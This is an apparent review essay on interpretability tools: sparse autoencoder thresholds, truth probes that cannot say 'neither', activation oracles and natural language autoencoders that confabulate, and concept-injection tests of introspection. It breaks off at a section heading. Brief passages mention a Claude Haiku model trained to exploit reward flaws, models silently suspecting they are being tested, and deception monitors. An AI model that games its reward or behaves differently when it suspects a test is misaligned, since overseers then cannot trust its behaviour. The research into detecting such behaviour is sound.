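A TopK autoencoder keeps the k highest scores. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature its own learned threshold and keeps every score above it. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, the number of active features can then vary from token to token. Suppose the only features are law, medicine and sport, k is 2 and every threshold is 3:

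| Text | Scores (law, medicine, sport) | TopK | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | 6, 2, 1 | Law, medicine | Law |
| Soup recipe | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Law, medicine | None |

TopK keeps the scores, so it loses less information than a softmax. A user who sees "law, 0.3" has some warning that the feature may be only weakly active, which the feature's name alone wouldn't give. TopK can also, in principle, activate fewer than k features. *AbsTopK* (2025) notes that the original version sets negative scores to zero, so this happens when fewer than k scores are positive.

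In TopK, whether a feature is active depends on the other features' scores. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) states that a feature is active only if its score beats the kth highest score among the others. If the court ruling also activated a crime feature with a score of 5, medicine would switch off even though its score would still be 2. With separate thresholds, adding crime would leave the rest of the list unchanged.

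Thresholds have a different weakness. The same paper tested whether active features in a JumpReLU autoencoder from the public Gemma Scope collection stayed on when the text was paraphrased. Those closest to their thresholds turned off 61.8% of the time, and those furthest above them 1.5% of the time. So an inactive feature may have only just missed its threshold, and a score well above the threshold is much better evidence than the feature merely being active.

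*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides some evidence of how the two designs respond to random noise added to feature scores before the active features are selected. JumpReLU had a target of 256 active features, but it activated only 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings and exceeded the target by 30% at another. TopK kept the same number active by design, even when noise changed which features it selected. The noise was present during training, so the thresholds could partly adapt to it, and the experiment is therefore only indirect evidence of how a finished autoencoder handles unfamiliar input.

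Even with a threshold, features may still activate on such input. Feature scores usually grow with the length of the activation, so a long activation unlike anything in the training data could push many features over their thresholds, much as the dog got a higher "car" logit than real cars. An unusual number of active features could at least be a warning sign, which TopK removes by fixing the number.

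Fixing the number of active features can also affect what the features mean. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that training with the wrong number produces incorrect features. It describes a compromise called BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a batch of inputs, so one input can have many active features and another few. During training, the features kept for one input depend on the other inputs in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this ranking, and the autoencoder can leave every feature off.

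## What does a probe trained on two opposites say about a case that is neither?

A two-sided probe can't return an empty result, as a sparse autoencoder with thresholds can, because its single score always falls on one side of a boundary or exactly on it. Truth probes are convenient for studying the consequences because researchers train them on a language model's activations for true and false statements, and statements that are neither are easy to write.

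### How to build a two-sided probe

The simplest method is the difference of means. Researchers average the activations for the true and false statements separately, then subtract the false average from the true one. The resulting direction points from the false statements to the true ones, and the boundary usually lies halfway between the two averages.

Logistic regression instead adjusts a list of weights until the sigmoid of the score predicts the training labels as well as possible. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the average from the activations and uses probes with no constant term, so the boundary passes through that average. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that logistic regression was among the most accurate methods it compared, and that the difference of means did reasonably well.

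Contrast-consistent search (CCS) doesn't need anyone to label statements as true or false. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, describe how it works. Each statement becomes a pair, such as "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No." A linear probe with a sigmoid gives each version a score between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the average of

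loss = (p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The squared difference pulls the two scores towards a sum of one, and the other term pulls the lower score towards zero. After training, the truth score for the statement is the average of p_yes and 1 − p_no.

| p_yes | p_no | Loss | Truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

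Two low scores would be the natural way to show that the model supports neither answer, but their loss is about 80 times that of a confident answer. The truth score also doesn't distinguish two low scores from two middling ones. Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged, so someone has to decide afterwards which end of the scale means "true".

### One boundary and no third region

All three methods produce a linear classifier that scores an activation h as w · h + b, where w is the direction and b is a constant. The activations that score zero form a flat boundary that splits the whole space in two. Dividing the score by the length of w gives the activation's distance from this boundary, with a sign that shows which side it is on. This calculation doesn't use the activation's distance from the training statements.

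Suppose the true statements have an average activation of (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The difference of means is (2, 0), so a statement's score is twice the first coordinate of its activation.

| Activation | Score | Sigmoid | Distance to nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a typical true statement | 2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| (−1, 0), a typical false statement | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| (0, 0), halfway between | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
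| (0, 8), unlike either | 0 | 0.50 | 8.1 |
| (3, 8), unlike either | 6 | 0.998 | 8.2 |

The activation at (3, 8) looks more true than a typical true statement, just as the dog got a higher "car" logit than real cars. An unfamiliar activation would land on the boundary, as (0, 8) does, only by luck. Even then, the score would be hard to interpret because, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't tell true from false there.

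### Cities that don't exist

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured how often this goes wrong in 16 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each. They wrote simple statements about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. Some were true, some were false, and some were about things that don't exist, such as the city of Staakess in the country of Marbate, or the drug Alostat for treating candigemia.

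A program invented the names by recording which letter fragments follow each other in real names and sampling new sequences. The researchers then removed any that were too similar to real ones. Of 500 invented city names, 219 remained after a check against a geographical database and a Google search. A model can't have learned where the invented city Staakess is, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad treat statements about it as neither true nor false for the model.

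They tested three two-sided probes on the last token of each statement: the difference of means; TTPD, which finds separate directions for truth and for the presence of "not"; and supervised PCA, which first reduces the activation to a few main directions. To let these probes reject a statement, they added conformal prediction, a calibration step that withholds a label when held-out examples don't support exactly one answer. They counted withheld labels as "neither". This method can only reject statements that score near the boundary between "true" and "false", because the formula they used always treats a score further out on the "true" side as better support for "true", however extreme the score is.

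The table shows the percentage of "neither" statements that each probe labelled true or false, averaged over the four Gemma models. The last row shows the three-class probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose as a remedy. The appendix gives the results for each model.

| Probe | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 85% | 77% | 79% |
| TTPD | 97% | 63% | 64% |
| Supervised PCA | 77% | 81% | 87% |
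| Three-class probe | 0% | 1% | 2% |

For the four Qwen models, the difference of means gave similar averages of 83% to 85%.

For the chat version of Gemma 2, TTPD labelled 98% of the "neither" statements about cities true. For the base version, it labelled 100% of them false. Half of these statements contain "not", so the dataset includes both the claim that Staakess is in Marbate and the claim that it isn't. TTPD therefore gave nearly every claim the same label as its negation, and which label it gave seems to depend on accidental features of the model and the probe. Some of the labels are still defensible. If no city called Staakess exists, the claim that it is in Marbate is arguably false, and a model might represent it that way.

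### Labels before the claim

The unfinished sentence "The city of Tokyo is in" is neither true nor false until the next word is added. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied the difference-of-means probe for Llama 3 8B to every token of several example texts. In five texts, it confidently labelled tokens that came before the claim was complete, including "the" and "of". In one text that continued after a false claim, the probe correctly labelled the full stop false, with a score of 0.39, but labelled the final question mark true, with a score of 0.95. It also confidently labelled some tokens in a text that made no factual claim.

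These examples come from one layer of one model, but a larger test across 16 models supports the same conclusion. In that test, the probes scored every token in a statement, and the highest-scoring token determined the statement's label. The labels were evaluated with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for random ones. On cities, the difference-of-means probes had coefficients between 0.60 and 0.80 when they used only the last token. With every token included, the coefficients were between 0 and 0.31, and for several models the probes labelled every statement true.

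That rule is harsh on a probe trained only on last tokens, since one stray token can decide the result. But anyone who runs a truth probe over ordinary text faces a similar problem, because nothing in the text marks where each claim ends.

### Adding "neither" to the list

The remedy replaces the single boundary with three probes, each of which separates one kind of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two. The negative examples for the "true" probe therefore include both false statements and statements about invented things, so "not true" has a broader meaning than "false".

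Each probe learns from whole statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad treat a statement as a bag of token activations and assume that only a few tokens in it carry the signal. For the "true" probe, training goes as follows:

1. They fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest possible margin between two groups. Every token from a false or "neither" statement should score −1 or lower. For a true statement, they set a target only for the average over its tokens. With ten tokens the target is −0.8, which is the average of one +1 and nine −1s.
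2. They score all the tokens from true statements with this classifier and keep a top fraction as positive examples. A token also has to come from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens become negative examples.
3. They fit an ordinary support vector machine to the relabelled tokens and ignore which statement each one came from.

The combined probe multiplies each of the three probes' scores by a fitted number, adds a second fitted number, and applies a softmax to get shares for "true", "false" and "neither". Conformal prediction then lets the combined probe abstain.

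In the example texts, the new probes left the tokens before the claim unlabelled. This is not very surprising, because the relabelling step used those tokens as negative examples.

The paper's main scores for the new probe leave out the statements on which it abstains. With every statement included, the probe averages 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on medicines and 0.87 on words across the 16 models. The difference of means averages about 0.68, 0.55 and 0.40. The new probe can abstain often. For the chat version of Gemma 7B, it abstained on 35% of the true statements about medicines and 35% of the false ones.

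The new probe also had an advantage because, unlike the two-sided probes, it was trained on statements about invented things. A simpler three-class probe, trained on the same kinds of statement as the new probe but only on their last tokens, helps to show where the improvement comes from. The table gives each probe's scores on the two subjects it was not trained on. The new probe's scores again include the statements on which it would abstain.

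| Training subject | Simpler three-class probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Words | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The two are close, so most of the ability to reject invented cities probably comes from having examples of "neither", regardless of how the probe handles the tokens. Training on whole statements helps when the position of the claim is unknown. When the highest-scoring token decided the label, the simpler probe's scores fell to 0.24, 0.37 and 0.40, while the new probe's scores, excluding abstentions, stayed between 0.82 and 0.88.

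Offering "neither" as an option doesn't ensure that a model will choose it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also asked the models a multiple-choice question that included it. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B chose it for 71% of the invented cities, far more than the 3% that the difference-of-means probe rejected for the same model. A biomedical version of Llama 3 never chose it, answering "true" for 18% of the invented cities and "false" for the other 82%.

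### What the third class leaves out

"Neither" here means a simple English statement about something invented. The datasets contain no opinions, vague claims, predictions or facts that depend on context. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for what a model doesn't know, and suggest testing on facts from after a model's training.

A probe could do well on these datasets by detecting strange names. Its success on new subjects doesn't rule this out, because the same kind of program invented the cities, medicines and words. A real town that is missing from the model's training data might have an ordinary name, and a model might have learned a real drug's name but not what the drug treats. The third class may not cover either case.

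The final softmax also brings back the problem from the soup recipe. Suppose the combined probe gives an invented city logits of −1 for "true", −2 for "false" and 1 for "neither", and gives a cooking instruction −9, −10 and −7. The shares are 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84 in both cases. The conformal step for the combined probe works from these shares, so it treats the two cases the same way. The three separate scores can be used to distinguish them, since all three are low for the instruction. In the example text without a factual claim, none of the separate probes, including the one for "neither", labelled the tokens. A user who wants to know whether any of the three classes applies should therefore look at the scores before the softmax.

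### Are true and false really opposites?

Using a single score for truth and falsehood assumes that a model represents them as two ends of one line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't, because the directions of their "true" and "false" probes are not exactly opposite. But the "neither" examples could produce part of this result even if the line existed. Suppose the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average "neither" statement at (0, 1). If each probe's direction is its own class's average minus the mean of the other two, the "true" direction is (1.5, −0.5) and the "false" direction is (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine between them is −0.8 instead of −1, although the average true and false statements differ only along the horizontal axis.

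*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) offers evidence without this complication, because its examples were all true or false answers to questions. The researchers found the direction that best separated true answers from false ones, then trained a second probe at right angles to it. The second probe also did better than chance, so some information about truth lies outside the best single direction.

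A direction can also influence the model's output and still be a poor guide to "neither" cases. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed activations along each probe's direction just before the word that completes a claim, and checked whether this changed the probability of the correct word more than that of a random one. At the stronger setting, TTPD had a statistically significant effect in 40 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 41 for the new "true" probe and 24 for the difference of means. Yet TTPD labelled 97% of the claims about invented cities true or false in the Gemma models.

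### Other tests of contrast-based probes

Even when every statement is true or false, a two-sided probe may separate the examples by some property other than truth. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warns that probes trained on one or a few datasets may fit irrelevant features of those datasets. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) summarizes related criticisms, including that a probe might detect common beliefs instead of true ones. Methods that don't use labels, such as CCS, can also fail when truth isn't the most prominent difference between the examples.

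Sadiekh and colleagues tested CCS on pairs of harmful and harmless statements in 16 models, from 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Some pairs differed only by the word "not", which they replaced with the meaningless string "ttt" as a control. If a probe still separates the pair equally well, it can't be relying on the meaning of the negation. The replacement lowered the scores of models that had seemed to separate harmful from harmless statements consistently, which suggests that negation mattered there. Scores didn't fall in models without such consistent representations.

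Other pairs matched a harmful stereotype with a positive statement on the same subject, for example that women are too emotional to lead and that women lead effectively in many fields. These statements conflict, but they aren't strict negations, so a model could reject both. Sadiekh and colleagues calculate a contradiction index that can reveal this:

index = p_yes(A) × p_yes(B) + p_no(A) × p_no(B)

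If the probe gives "yes" a score of 0.92 for one statement and 0.14 for the other, and the "no" scores are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.20. If it gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 for both statements, the index is 0.82. Reversing those scores, so that both statements get a high "no", also gives 0.82. A high index therefore suggests that the probe isn't scoring the pair as opposites, but the user has to check the individual scores to see whether both statements scored high on "yes" or on "no".

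### When every case is one or the other

A two-sided probe doesn't need a region for "neither" if every case it is used on is either true or false. Evidence against "false" is then evidence for "true", and a well-calibrated sigmoid gives a real probability. The results of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad support this for the simplest dataset. In the Gemma and Qwen models, the difference-of-means probe gave the opposite label to at most 9% of true statements about real cities and at most 6% of false ones. On medicines and words, the figure was usually around 10%.

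The reply is sound, but its condition applies to the model's internal state as well as to the world. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false. A model that never encountered Bissau in training has no information either way, so for that model the statement resembles the ones about Staakess. Someone using a truth probe to find out what a model believes needs to know that the model has a belief on the subject, and a list of statements that are all true or false doesn't establish that. Researchers also train monitors on pairs such as honest and deceptive, where even the text itself may be neither.

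## Do free-text explanations of activations avoid forced answers?

A truth probe can only place an activation on a scale between two ends that its designer chose. Some newer tools instead give the activation to a language model, which describes it in ordinary sentences without a fixed scale or list of candidates. The model can mention cooking, for example, even if no researcher thought of that topic. It could also write that it recognizes nothing in the activation, but the usual training and prompts do little to encourage this.

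### Putting an activation into words

An activation oracle, usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, answers questions about an activation. A researcher inserts the activation into the oracle's early layers and asks, for example, "What language is this text in?" Training requires activations whose content the researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a chatbot for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from that conversation and a question about how the chatbot engages the user. It learns to answer that the chatbot presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

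A natural language autoencoder works without a question. Anthropic published the method in May 2026. It uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it in four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a list of numbers, which is its estimate of the activation.

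Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, then trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that bring the estimate closer to the original:

reward = −(squared distance between the activation and the estimate)

Researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

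The fraction of variance explained is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. If the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A language model that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense about it, so the verbalizer needs initial training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stopped. They trained both copies on these descriptions before starting reinforcement learning.

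The verbalizer's prompt requires an explanation with four or five snippets for every activation and offers no way to report that an activation has no describable content. The verbalizer also receives every activation rescaled to the same length, so, like cosine similarity, it can't distinguish a strong activation from a faint one.

### What a question gives away

The question "What is the patient's name?" works like a candidate set because it limits the answer to names and presupposes that the activation contains one. An oracle that has learned which names are common can answer fluently without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point about a model that seemed to infer that its user was Russian. An oracle asked whether the user is Russian could guess "yes", whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian does so without that hint.

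In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often oracles answer and how good the answers are. They trained an activation oracle and a similar system, LatentQA, on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Each of the 1,560 test texts came with one question about its gist and one about a detail. A judge model graded each answer against the text, on a scale from 0 (unsupported) to 4 (correct).

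The activation oracle answered 99.9% of the questions and LatentQA answered all of them. The activation oracle's average grade was only 38% of the maximum on gist and 47% on details, and LatentQA's was 42% and 53%. These averages include partial credit, so the share of fully correct answers can't be higher. Every question in the training data came with an answer, so neither system was trained to decline.

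The guessing is easier to see with specific facts. Zhao and colleagues wrote 250 one-sentence patient summaries, each with a name, an age, a sex and a complaint, and asked about each item. They compared the oracles with their own method, which separates reading from answering. One model, the inverter, tries to reconstruct the original sentence from the activation before any question is asked. Another model then answers using only the reconstructed sentence.

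| Method | Correct name | Wrong name | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 100% |
| Text first | 0% | 6% | 96% |
| Text first, after preference training | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| No information | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The oracles clearly used the activation, since they nearly always got the patient's sex right. But they gave a name just as readily, and it was almost always wrong. The "wrong name" column somewhat overstates how often they invented names, because it includes initials and placeholders such as "NAME_1", though a placeholder still doesn't indicate that the name is missing.

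Some wrong answers look like defaults. For a 17-year-old with chest pain, both oracles gave the age as 35, gave the complaint as a sore throat with a fever of 38.5°C, and mentioned the blood thinner warfarin. The activation may have contributed to some of these details, but none of them were in the summary.

The text-first method mostly left names out, which is an improvement. But after the inverter was trained on preferences to favour rewritten sentences that preserved the gist and details of ordinary texts, its accuracy on the patient's sex fell to 70%, the same as with no information.

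Listing the options in the question reveals even more. Zhao and colleagues also tested harmful requests, using an open question about what the user wanted and a question that listed ten categories of harm. With no information, a model scored 0.07 on the open question and 0.26 on the list. The activation oracle scored 0.54 and 0.63, so its lead over an uninformed guess was smaller on the list (0.37) than on the open question (0.47).

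Wording can have a similar effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10%. One pair was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question supplies an explanation, so the oracle can only answer yes or no.

### Right continuation, wrong claims

Free-text explanations still contain guesses, even though no question is asked. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open-weight models. In one test, a language model had to pick the true continuation of the original text from ten options, given only the explanation. In another, a judge model that could see the original text split each explanation into claims and checked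 them.

| Model under study | Reader picked the true continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The claims in the last column are about text the model had already read. The judge skipped predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation, which it couldn't check. The two columns also come from different sets of texts, but the gap between them is probably too large for that to explain it.

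An explanation can get the theme right and nearly every detail wrong. One source text in the study gives the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contained three confabulated versions: first Kristopher Ellis as his full name, then Scott Gellell as his last name, then Tracy Ellzell as his full name. A reader with only this explanation would still know that the passage is about somebody's real name, and could pick its continuation from a list of ten if the other nine were about unrelated subjects such as football or tax law.

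Lek and colleagues don't explain how they chose the nine wrong continuations. If they took them from unrelated documents, one or two true claims about the subject would be enough for a nearly perfect score. False claims can also raise the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an explanation that mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean royal chronicle that the text never referred to. Because the text was about Korean historical records, the false claim would still lead a reader to the right continuation.

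The reader would have picked a continuation even if all ten had been wrong, so the choice is only relative evidence, like law's lead over medicine on the soup recipe.

### A test in which the theme doesn't help

Lek and colleagues also built a harder test from 658 pairs of similarly worded texts. For each pair, they wrote a question that the two texts answer differently. For example, if one text is "Alice lent Bob a book" and the other is "Bob lent Alice a book", the question is who lent the book. An explanation that only mentions lending a book doesn't answer that question.

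The reader chose between the two answers with no explanation, with the explanation of the right text, and with the explanation of its partner. With no explanation, it was at chance, which is 50%. If p is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer, the test measures two things:

gain = log(p with the right explanation / 0.5)

penalty = log(0.5 / p with the partner's explanation)

Lek and colleagues applied this test to autoencoders they had trained with Anthropic's recipe. Late in training, the average gain was between 0.31 and 0.49, depending on the model, and the average penalty was between 0.91 and 1.86. These figures correspond to a probability of about 68% to 82% for the correct answer with the right explanation and 8% to 20% with the partner's. The explanations contain some specific information, but much less than a score of 97% or more on the ten continuations might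 suggest.

Most of the difference between the two explanations comes from the penalty, so the partner's explanation misleads the reader more than the right one helps. This is partly a result of the log scale. The gain can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, because the reader starts at 50%, whereas the penalty has no upper limit. Suppose each explanation leads the reader to give 90% to the right answer for its own text. The gain is then log(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.59. Since the two texts have opposite answers, the partner's explanation leaves only 10% for the correct one, so these good explanations produce a large penalty of log(0.5 / 0.1), or 1.61.

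### Rebuilding an activation from false text

The reward helps explain the false claims, because it depends on whether the reconstructor can use the text, not on whether the text is true. If the verbalizer mentions the same royal chronicle whenever it describes Korean history, the reconstructor can learn what that mention indicates, even if the mention is false.

Better reconstruction did not reduce the share of false claims in either of two studies. The share rose as reconstruction improved in the autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained, and stayed roughly constant in those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained.

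Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for deliberately false descriptions and used them to prepare the two copies in an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. After reinforcement learning, this autoencoder explained 68% of the variance in the activations, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. An autoencoder that started from ordinary descriptions explained 70%, and the share of its claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

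The result is less strange because the false descriptions contained some truth. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else, and the passage about the last word seems to matter most for reconstruction. The experiment used only one small model and 20,000 documents, but it shows that two autoencoders can rebuild activations about equally well while differing greatly in how much of their text is plausible.

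In another version of the experiment, every starting description ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation can't help the reconstructor tell them apart, so the reward favors using the space for something else. Training can still leave in false claims that vary with the activation.

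Lek and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the reward. Their reconstructor learns which range of activations fits a description, instead of producing a single estimate. With this change, the share of checkable claims that were unsupported or contradicted fell from 78–84% to 61–73% in the three models they tested, with little change in how useful the explanations were to the reader.

### Themes and repeated claims

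Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the explanations to look for unspoken suspicion that a conversation is a test, but they don't recommend taking each claim literally. They read explanations for their themes and give more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several tokens. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about other details. Claims that recurred across explanations of a text's last ten tokens were also more likely to be true.

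Another, more direct check was to delete one claim from an explanation and measure how much worse the reconstruction became. This compares a claim with its own absence, so it resembles absolute evidence. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims on the right theme worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones, and the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

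A default guess can recur across neighbouring activations as easily as a fact, because the activations come from almost the same text and go through the same verbalizer. A repeated claim is more convincing when similar claims could have appeared and didn't.

The Russian case meets that condition. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model switched to it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, which would be unlikely if the verbalizer were just guessing. Evidence that didn't depend on the autoencoder came later, when the researchers found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

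A missing theme is harder to interpret. The researchers examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Explanations from an autoencoder for a layer just before the model's midpoint discussed those flaws as a general subject. Explanations from an autoencoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't, although they often mentioned individual flaws.

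### Asking the model about its own state

A model can also describe its own activations without a separate verbalizer. The standard test comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told a model that researchers might inject a "thought", then added a concept vector to its activations. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported the injection and named the concept, but Lindsey warns that the rest of such a report may be confabulation.

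*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) separates detection from identification. Detection is a yes-or-no judgment, and trials without an injection show how often the model wrongly answers "yes". In forced identification, the researchers remove that choice by beginning the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and letting the model finish the sentence.

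Gemma 3 27B detected about 39% of injections and made no false reports, but when forced to identify the concept, it named the right one about 58% of the time. It could therefore often name a concept whose presence it would have denied. This can happen because adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has detected anything.

Detection and forced identification also seem to rely on largely separate parts of the network. Certain features promote "no" by default, and an injection suppresses them. When the researchers returned these features to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

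A "yes" isn't absolute evidence either unless the model usually answers "no" when nothing has been injected. The version of Gemma without chat training reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. Its answers therefore didn't help show whether a thought had been injected, even though its detection rate alone looks as good as the chat version's.

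When a model has little evidence about content, it tends to give a default answer. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected 54% of the injections at its best layer, but it named no more than 14% of the concepts correctly at any layer. When it reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%.

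When asked to name a word, with no mention of injections, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Its wrong names therefore look more like a prior than a reading of the activation. Such a prior doesn't explain Llama's preference, since Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% on the same request.

Neither model reported a thought in trials without an injection, but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the actual false positive rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. Injections also produced some plainly false reports. With one combination of layer and strength, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, although it detected injected thoughts at a higher rate.

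In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, gave the model a numbered list of them, and normalized its scores for the nine numbers, leaving out "no injection". With the most favourable prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". When either of those two was injected, the highest score always went to a different concept. Leaving out "no injection" suited their purpose, because every trial in this test contained one of the nine concepts.

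A model's "no" can also depend on the prompt. In one experiment, when the model was asked only whether there had been an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. Adding a document about how a model might detect such changes raised these probabilities to 39.9% and 0.8%.

A model that reliably answers "yes" when asked whether its activations were altered may only be detecting that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in trials with only normal and injected activations, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same cases. They added trials in which the prompt itself pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered the activations. Four open-weight models frequently reported these as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The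 original test had no cases that could separate the two explanations, the same gap as in a truth probe that has never been given a statement about an invented city.

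## When is a comparison the right question to ask?

Most of the mistakes described so far come from using relative evidence to decide whether something is present. Relative evidence is better suited to explaining why a network gave one output instead of another, because then nobody doubts that the output occurred.

### Why this and not that?

According to a common view in philosophy and social science, someone who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) takes this view from Tim Miller's 2019 review and gives the example of a model that reads a letter and answers that Ann will travel "by train". The letter mentions meeting her at the train station, which explains why the answer isn't "on foot".

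Yin and Neubig (2022) applied the idea to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, citing an essay by Peter Lipton, the philosopher from the "bad lot" debate. GPT-2, an early language model, completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods score each input word by its influence on the output, and they usually score the last word, "from", highest. That explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but little else. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "barking" and not "crying", the word that stood out was "dog", and it changed to "stop" when the alternative was "walking".

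To get these answers, they attributed the difference between the two words' scores instead of the score for "barking" alone. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had done something similar for text classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, keeping only the part of an activation that lies along the direction separating the chosen class from the alternative. In the earlier car and truck example, this would keep the dog's 9 on the "car" axis and discard the 12 that was evidence it was neither.

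Contrastive explanations helped people only slightly in a study by Yin and Neubig, who asked ten graduate students which of two words GPT-2 preferred. The students were right 61% of the time with no explanation, 63–64% with ordinary attributions and 65–66% with contrastive ones. When GPT-2's choice was wrong, students given contrastive explanations were right only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

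Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the approach to real benchmark failures. They looked for the token where an answer first went wrong and an alternative token that would have corrected it. They found such a pair in 17% of failures on agent tasks, about 20% on both coding and instruction following, and 41% on mathematics. Their criteria were strict, but most failures had no obvious alternative to compare with the wrong token.

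When there was a pair to compare, the researchers judged that the attributions often suggested a cause. One small model put a comma in a travel itinerary although the prompt forbade commas, and the heatmap showed that the word "commas" hadn't counted against the comma, as it did in a larger model. Many of the mathematical errors, such as a wrong digit in 1.0175 to the 20th power, remained unexplained.

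A contrastive question takes the chosen output as given. This is reasonable for GPT-2's "barking", because anyone can check that the model wrote it, but not for a concept scorer's answer of "law" for the soup recipe, because that answer is itself in doubt.

### Attributing a logit or a probability

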